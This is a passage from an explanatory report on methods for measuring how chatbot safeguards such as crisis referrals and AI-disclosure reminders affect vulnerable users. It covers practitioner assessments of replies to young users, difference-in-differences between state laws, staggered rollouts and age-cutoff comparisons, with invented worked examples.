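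Official statistics will not fill the gap soon. From July 2027, California will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. Operators must not identify users in these reports and do not have to say what happened to them. Ten referrals to one person will count the same as one referral to each of ten people. The total could rise because more users are in crisis, because detection has improved or because the product has grown.

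### Practitioners' judgments about young users

Experts can suggest groups that no company has thought to examine. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), 19 practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, many of them social workers, therapists or psychologists, assessed chatbots' replies to scenarios that the researchers wrote based on documented harms to children. The 12 scenarios covered subjects such as abuse, eating disorders and isolation. Each practitioner saw two or three of them, with two real chatbot replies to each, and said whether each reply would leave the young person better off, worse off or much the same.

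Several thought a refusal could do harm. One said a child who has always been told that nobody will help may take a refusal as proof and stop asking anyone for help. Another said a young person who does not see a relationship as abusive would not call a number labelled "national sexual assault." A third worried that advice to talk to a parent could backfire if the parent is addicted to drugs. But others valued helplines, and most wanted chatbots to direct young people to human support.

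Some practitioners also wanted chatbots to state clearly that they are AI, and one feared that a child who believes a chatbot is a person will not seek real therapy. Another warned that a harsh reminder, amounting to "I'm not your friend, go away," could make a young person more anxious. These views support both disclosure in general and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's point that its wording matters.

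Judging that a reply leaves someone worse off means guessing both potential outcomes, how the person would fare with the reply and without it. Practitioners' guesses are better than most because they have seen many young people in trouble, but they were judging single replies to invented children and could not follow anyone afterwards. Their comments are most useful for deciding which features to record before a trial, such as whether a young person has a trustworthy adult at home or has asked for help before and been turned away.

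Cha and colleagues also explain that such a trial would struggle to recruit the young people at highest risk. Research on minors often needs parental consent, and this group is the least likely to take part. A change that applies to every minor reaches them too, so measuring its effects could reveal harm that a consent-based trial would miss.

### Comparing people before and after a change

Adding a comparison group makes a before-and-after study much stronger. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of nearly 2,000 Reddit users who took up Replika. The researchers compared each user's posts from the year before they first mentioned Replika with those from the year after, and used similar people as a comparison group. Replika users' later posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. However,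 people choose when to start using a companion, and many may do so when their lives are already getting worse. Studying a law or an update has the advantage that users do not choose when it takes effect.

The method that suits state laws is called difference-in-differences. Analysts take the change in one state and subtract the change in another state where the law did not apply. Washington and Oregon offer a promising pair. From January 2027, Washington requires regular reminders for adults, while Oregon requires a notice only if adults might take the chatbot for a person. Both states start to require crisis referrals at the same time, so those referrals should largely cancel out. The results might look like this, in an invented example:

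| Adults doing well | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, Washington | 40% | 33% | −7 |
| Isolated, Oregon | 42% | 39% | −3 |
| Everyone else, Washington | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Everyone else, Oregon | 78% | 76% | −2 |

The estimated effect is −7 − (−3) = −4 points on isolated adults and 0 − (−2) = +2 points on everyone else. Isolated adults would be a harmed group, but if the group is small, the harm could easily go unnoticed in the state's average.

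This assumes that, without Washington's reminders, each group would have changed by the same amount in both states. Analysts can check whether each group changed by similar amounts in the two states in earlier months, but a later event could still affect only one state. If a large mental health service closed in Washington in February, its effect would look like an effect of the law. Surveying a million more users would not solve this problem, but including more states with and without the law would help.

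The estimate covers adults in Washington, including those who never chat for three hours. It applies to the whole law, which also requires measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human. The comparison fails if companies show the same reminders everywhere. Gluck expects that some may apply Washington's one-hour interval for minors to all users, which would be simpler than working out who is a minor. Analysts therefore need to know which reminders people saw, as well as where they live.

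### Introducing a safeguard in stages

A company can release a safeguard to some accounts in January, others in February and so on, and use the accounts still waiting as a comparison group. If it picks the order at random, this is a randomised trial until the last group gets the safeguard. If it starts with one country or with paying users, it has to assume that the early and late groups would have changed in the same way without the safeguard. In both cases, it also has to assume that people don't react to the safeguard before they get it, which is doubtful if the news is full of complaints about it.

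The design can cover all users except those in the last wave, because by then no users without the safeguard remain for comparison. It also works only for short-term effects. With four monthly waves, the company has at most three months to compare the first wave with users who don't yet have the safeguard.

Analysts can get the sign wrong if they use people who already have the safeguard as the comparison. Suppose that a reminder lowers the share of isolated users doing well by 2 points in its first month and by a total of 6 points in its second. In February, the second wave falls by 2 points as its reminders begin, and the first wave falls by a further 4. Subtracting one change from the other gives

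−2 − (−4) = +2 points

The reminder would seem to help the second wave, even though it harms both waves. Comparing each wave only with users who have not yet received it avoids this mistake.

### Users on either side of an age limit

California's repeated reminders stop at 18, so a company could compare users just under that age with users just over it. The study of kidney alerts in Wales similarly compared patients on either side of the alert threshold. This method requires that nothing else affecting the outcome changes abruptly at the cutoff.

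Users just under and just over 18 are hard to compare because so much else changes at that age. Many people leave school or home, and a company may remove parental controls and other protections on the same birthday. Data from before the law can help. Suppose that in 2025, 70% of users just under 18 were doing well, compared with 66% of those just over. In 2026, with reminders for the younger group, the figures are 67% and 66%. The younger group's lead has shrunk from 4 points to 1, which suggests that the reminders lowered the share doing well by 3 points. The 2026 figures alone would suggest that the reminders raised it by 1 point. Comparing the two years assumes that nothing else tied to the age of 18 changed between them. California's law also brought in other protections for minors, so the 3-point drop might be due to the whole package.

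The age on an account may also be false. California requires the reminders only for users whom the operator knows to be minors, so a 16-year-old who claims to be 19 may never see one. If some teenagers change their stated age to escape the reminders, the users still listed as under 18 are no longer comparable with those listed as 18 or over. An unusual number of accounts just over 18 would suggest that this has happened.

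Even a clean result would apply only to people close to their eighteenth birthday. It would be little help in judging the effect on a 13-year-old, and no help with the isolated adults Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about. For those adults, comparing Washington with Oregon is the better test.
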